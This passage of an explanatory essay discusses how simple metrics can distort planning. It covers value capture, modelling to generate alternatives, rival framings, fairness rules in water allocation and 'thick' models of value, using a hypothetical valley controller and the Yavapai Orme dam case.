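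A plan that avoids the graves still costs more, and whoever pays for it can fairly ask how much. The designers can answer without putting a price on the graves themselves, by telling residents that the plan costs $40,000 more and letting them decide whether to pay it.

### When a measure changes what people want

Using a number can also change what people care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to act on that version instead. For example, a person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about the daily count.

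In the valley, new operators might take the job because they want people to have the water they need. But their screens show reliability and their bonuses depend on it, and after a few years they think of a good summer as one with 97% reliability. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops matching what people want. With value capture, people come to want the measure itself, so they no longer notice a mismatch. Value capture would weaken several remedies for a bad proxy. Operators who are supposed to stop the controller when things get worse would judge it only by reliability, and a system that learned its values from them would learn to optimize for reliability too.

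Nguyen accepts that institutions need simple numbers because they are easy to pass between people with different backgrounds. His claim about value capture rests on philosophical argument and everyday examples rather than measurements of how often it occurs.

The opposite happened at Fort McDowell. Having to explain why the agency's categories didn't fit made the Yavapai more articulate about what the land meant to them and prouder of their history. But they had a community outside the agency where they could keep their own view, and an operator who spends every working day in front of the reliability chart may not have one.

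### Modelling to generate alternatives

Arizona got its compromise because a law made the agency look for one. A planning method known as modelling to generate alternatives makes that search routine. In 1979, the engineer Downey Brill argued that models of public problems always leave out some objectives, so the plan with the best score is probably not the best plan. He suggested using optimisation to find good plans that are very different from each other. In 1982, Brill, Shoou-Yuh Chang and Lewis Hopkins described a way to do this:

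1. Find the plan with the lowest cost, *C\**.
2. Decide how much extra cost is acceptable.
3. Within that allowance, find a plan that makes as little use as possible of the measures in earlier plans.
4. Repeat until no new measures appear.

In symbols, each new search solves

$$\min_{x \in F} \ \sum_{k \in K} x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) \le (1 + \varepsilon)\, C^{*}$$

where *x<sub>k</sub>* is how much the plan uses measure *k*, *K* is the set of measures that earlier plans used, and *ε* is the allowance.

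Suppose the valley must save 20 units of electricity in a hot week. The controller could turn off the farm's pumps at a cost of 5 per unit saved, cut power to the packing shed at 5.15, or slow the town's pumps at 5.25. Any one of these measures could save all 20 units, and the controller could also combine them. These figures include only the costs that appear in the operators' accounts.

| Plan | Cost | What the cost leaves out |
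|---|---|---|
| Turn off the farm's pumps | 100 | The farm loses its crop |
| Cut the shed's power | 103 | The crew loses its afternoons |
| Slow the town's pumps | 105 | Households have weak water pressure |

The first plan is the cheapest, at 100 units, and shuts off the farm's pumps. An allowance of 5% permits any plan that costs up to 105. The next search looks for a plan that leaves the farm's pumps on. Suppose several plans do this and the software returns the cheapest of them, which cuts the shed's power. The last search avoids both measures and finds a plan that slows the town's pumps. An ordinary optimiser would have reported only the first plan. With all three, residents can see that 5 more units of cost would spare both the farm and the crew.

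The allowance strongly affects who can be spared. At 2%, the town's pumps could provide only 8 of the 20 units, and the farm's would have to provide the other 12. Setting the allowance is therefore a decision about the farm, even if the engineers think of it as a technical setting. A small allowance spares people more when the last gains require large sacrifices, as in the earlier example of reliability and small farms.

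The method doesn't require anyone to list the omitted features in advance, but somebody has to recognise them in the finished plans. The second plan, which is to cut the shed's power, looks like a reasonable compromise unless someone reviewing it knows that this sends the pickers home.

### Letting people steer the search

Energy planners now use this method widely, because a national energy system can have a huge number of designs that cost nearly the same. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (2025), Francesco Lombardi and Stefan Pfenninger bring stakeholders into the search. Stakeholders first look through designs close to the lowest cost. The modellers then use their preferences to direct another search, which produces new designs closer to what the stakeholders wanted.

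This improves on showing people a finished list, because they often work out what matters to them by reacting to something concrete. In the valley, residents who saw the three plans might ask for one that slows the town's pumps on some days and uses the shed's power only on Sundays, when nobody is picking. Nothing in the first search distinguished Sundays from other days. But if the modellers turn everyone's reactions into a single direction for the next search, they still have to combine conflicting preferences, and they face the same problems as any voting rule.

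### Rival framings

Designers can also vary the objective itself. Julianne Quinn and colleagues called this "rival framings" in a 2017 study of the Red River in Vietnam. They optimised the operation of the river's four largest reservoirs several times, each time using different plausible formulas for the same aims of hydropower, farm water supply and flood protection for Hanoi. Plans that minimised expected flood damage increased the risk of a catastrophic flood in favour of hydropower. Formulas based on the worst simulated case were unstable and represented the trade-offs poorly. An analyst using only one of these formulas could easily have missed its side effects.

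Equality can be defined in even more ways. Rimon (2023), in *Exploring distributive justice in water resource allocation*, a master's thesis at Delft, tested six definitions on a model of the Conowingo Reservoir in the eastern United States. The model had six objectives, including hydropower revenue and cooling for a nuclear plant, and Rimon added a seventh to make the results for those six more equal. The six definitions combined two measures of inequality, the Gini coefficient and a measure based on squared differences, with three ways of summarising the year.

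The measure based on squares produced more equal results, while the Gini coefficient kept more of the efficiency. Using the yearly average changed the plans most. A version that divided the variation over the year by the average improved neither equality nor efficiency. An engineer who chose that version for convenience could report that the model included equality even though the results were no more equal. All six versions measured equality between uses of water, such as power and cooling, not between people.

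Who counts as an equal matters at least as much as the formula. *Integrating equity and justice principles in water resources modeling and management* (Yalew, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) describes three imaginary irrigation schemes that together need 18.65 million cubic metres of water but have 15 million. One commercial farmer runs Scheme A, a thousand smallholders share Scheme B, and two commercial farmers run Scheme C. The table applies three simple rules to the paper's figures, assuming that each harvest grows in proportion to the water it receives.

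| Rule | A (million m³) | B (million m³) | C (million m³) | Total harvest (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest harvest | 6.25 | 5.35 | 3.40 | 9,675 |
| Equal shares, up to what each scheme needs | 5.80 | 5.80 | 3.40 | 9,540 |
| In proportion to need | 5.03 | 7.24 | 2.73 | 9,249 |

Giving each scheme an equal share of the water seems less fair when the schemes have different numbers of farmers. The one farmer in Scheme A gets as much as the thousand smallholders in Scheme B combined, who get 5,800 cubic metres each. All three rules come within 5% of the largest harvest, so output gives little reason to prefer one over another.

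Yalew and colleagues also describe a real scheme that counted people differently. In the Pani Panchayat groups, which began in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the late 1970s, each family could irrigate half an acre per member, up to 2.5 acres. Landless labourers received the same entitlement, which went with them to whichever landowner employed them. A similar rule in the valley would give the picking crew bargaining power, since the estate would get more water by hiring them. Searching over the canal's gates and pumps would not have produced this rule, because it changes who holds the water rights. Yalew and colleagues want models to compare several principles of fairness, but accept that fairness may not always be fully quantifiable.

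### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues argue that utility functions and preference rankings can't distinguish a lasting value from a passing wish, and that ordinary text has too little structure for a machine to reason with reliably. They instead propose "thick models of value", which would record values and norms, along with their social setting, in a structured form that a system could apply to new situations.

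For example, a thin record might show only that a picker accepted a short day. A thick one could add that she values sending money home every week, that she took the short day because the estate offered nothing else, and that a day's notice would let her find other work. A controller with the thick record could work out that moving the power cut to a day she had already planned to take off would do her less harm, even if nobody had asked her.

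Schmer-Galunder also argues for "thick" alignment, but doubts that a system can extract values from people at all. She borrows the idea of thick description from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A camera records the same eyelid movement for a wink and a twitch, and only someone who understands the situation can tell which it was. Schmer-Galunder therefore wants affected communities to have more authority over how a system interprets their values, and wants to protect some things from optimisation altogether.

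The Orme study gives her doubts some support. Its planners also had a structured account of Yavapai life, and Espeland reports that dividing the culture into separate effects hid how closely its parts were connected. A thick model would probably do better if the Yavapai wrote and corrected it themselves, but the model still wouldn't specify what the controller should do when two well-described values conflict.

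### Time, long lists and who chooses

All of these methods take time. The second Orme study ran for about three years, and the Yavapai spent much longer defending their land. People can't meet before every decision of a controller that acts every five minutes. They could still use these methods to set rules for the valley that last a season, such as which pumps to slow first in a heatwave, and have the controller apply those rules to each decision.

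The number of options also grows quickly. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions allow more than a million plans. If a search returns even fifty, residents may get tired and leave the final choice to whoever has the patience to read them all. Showing three or four very different plans is more manageable, but it gives whoever picks them a great deal of influence.

The most serious drawback of leaving part of a choice outside the formula is that a person then has to decide it. If the estate's manager chooses from the valley's three plans, the crew may lose its afternoons without anyone having to justify the loss. The historian Theodore Porter, whose work Espeland cites, argues that officials turn to numbers largely to defend themselves against suspicions of bias. Those suspicions are often reasonable. A published formula that includes the crew's lost pay gives the crew some protection from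 a manager who would rather ignore it.

The valley could reduce this problem by letting each affected group add a plan to the list, and by requiring whoever chooses to publish the reasons and the extra cost. The Yavapai had a settled community, experienced leaders and sympathetic reporters when their case was decided. A crew that leaves after six weeks has none of these, so someone would have to be responsible for adding its plan to the list.
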